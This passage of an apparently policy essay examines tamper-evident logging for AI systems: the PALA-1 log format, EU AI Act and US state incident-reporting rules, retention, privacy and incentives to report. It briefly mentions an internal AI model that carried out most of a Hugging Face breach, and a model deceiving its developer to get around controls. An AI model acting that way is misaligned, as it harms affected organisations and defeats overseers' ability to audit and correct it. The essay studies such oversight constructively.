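*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) describes a log format for AI systems and robots that can't spare the computing power to sign every entry and can't contact a witness. Each entry has a header of at least 156 bytes, which contains the previous entry's hash and a hash of the entry's contents. An auditor can check the chain from the headers alone, without seeing what the system said or did. For a million entries with minimum-size headers, that means reading 156 MB.

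The format has a field for a hash of the model, because the first question after an incident is which weights produced the output. If the system drops entries to save space, it has to add an entry recording that it did, and it can't drop that entry.

PALA-1 treats three questions separately: whether the chain is consistent, whether it is complete when compared with a head stored elsewhere, and whether it existed by a certain date. This is useful because a vendor might otherwise present a consistent chain as proof of all three. Consistency alone is weak evidence in this format because there are no signatures, so an operator who controls the storage could rewrite the whole chain and recompute every hash. A stored head would expose the rewrite only if the operator couldn't change that head too. Only an outside witness can confirm that the chain existed by a certain date.

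A chip could make up for this by occasionally signing a head. PALA-1 would still not rule out that the software falsified the entry when writing it. It is also an early draft, dated 3 September 2026, that expires in March 2027 unless renewed.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

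California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. Neither law requires a running log of what a model does.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
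| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |

None of the three laws appears to require tamper-evident logs, let alone hardware-backed ones. Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers logging, doesn't mention signatures or independent verification. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an opinion post by the developer of a logging tool, argues that the article still calls for records that an outsider can check without trusting the operator, which would be a sensible rule.

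It is also doubtful how far these laws would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites a legal analysis that found the AI Act applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, but he considers the practical duties undeveloped. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

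Where a reporting duty applies, the developer and the regulator may disagree about when the reporting period began. Under a 15-day rule, a developer that discovered an incident on 20 July would have until 4 August to report it. If a regulator could show that the developer had discovered it on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July. The evidence of when the developer discovered the incident is in alerts and staff messages, so those need protection against later editing at least as much as the chip's log does.

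### Privacy, retention and candour

Agents' transcripts can contain customers' messages, passwords and medical details. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology. With a hash tree, the operator could disclose only the 200 entries that concern an incident, but investigators would still need a way to check that the operator hadn't left out relevant ones.

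Logs also have to be kept long enough. OpenAI's agents are first known to have written an arbitrary file to Artifactory on 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. A recorder that overwrote its contents after a month would have lost the record of that write before the alert. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough here, but not for a dispute that begins eighteen months after the event, one of the situations the post on Article 12 describes.

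Privacy is a stronger reason to delete transcripts than storage, since 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would take up 26 GB at four bytes per token. In PALA-1, an operator can encrypt an entry and later destroy the key, which makes the contents unreadable while the chain still verifies. An operator could misuse this to destroy evidence while claiming to protect data. Destroying keys should therefore need the same kind of outside approval as resetting a chip, and should stop as soon as someone reports an incident.

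Detailed logs may also discourage operators from reporting. If a log is opened only after the operator reports an incident, an operator with something embarrassing in its log has a reason not to report. Staff might also put less in writing, or move risky tests to machines without logs. SB 53 slightly reduces the deterrent to reporting by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. American aviation offers more protection, since pilots can report safety problems to NASA and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

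An AI regulator could offer similar leniency for prompt reports. It could also open a few sealed logs at random, or release all of them after a delay as Petrie and Aarne suggest, so an operator who stayed silent couldn't count on its log staying sealed.
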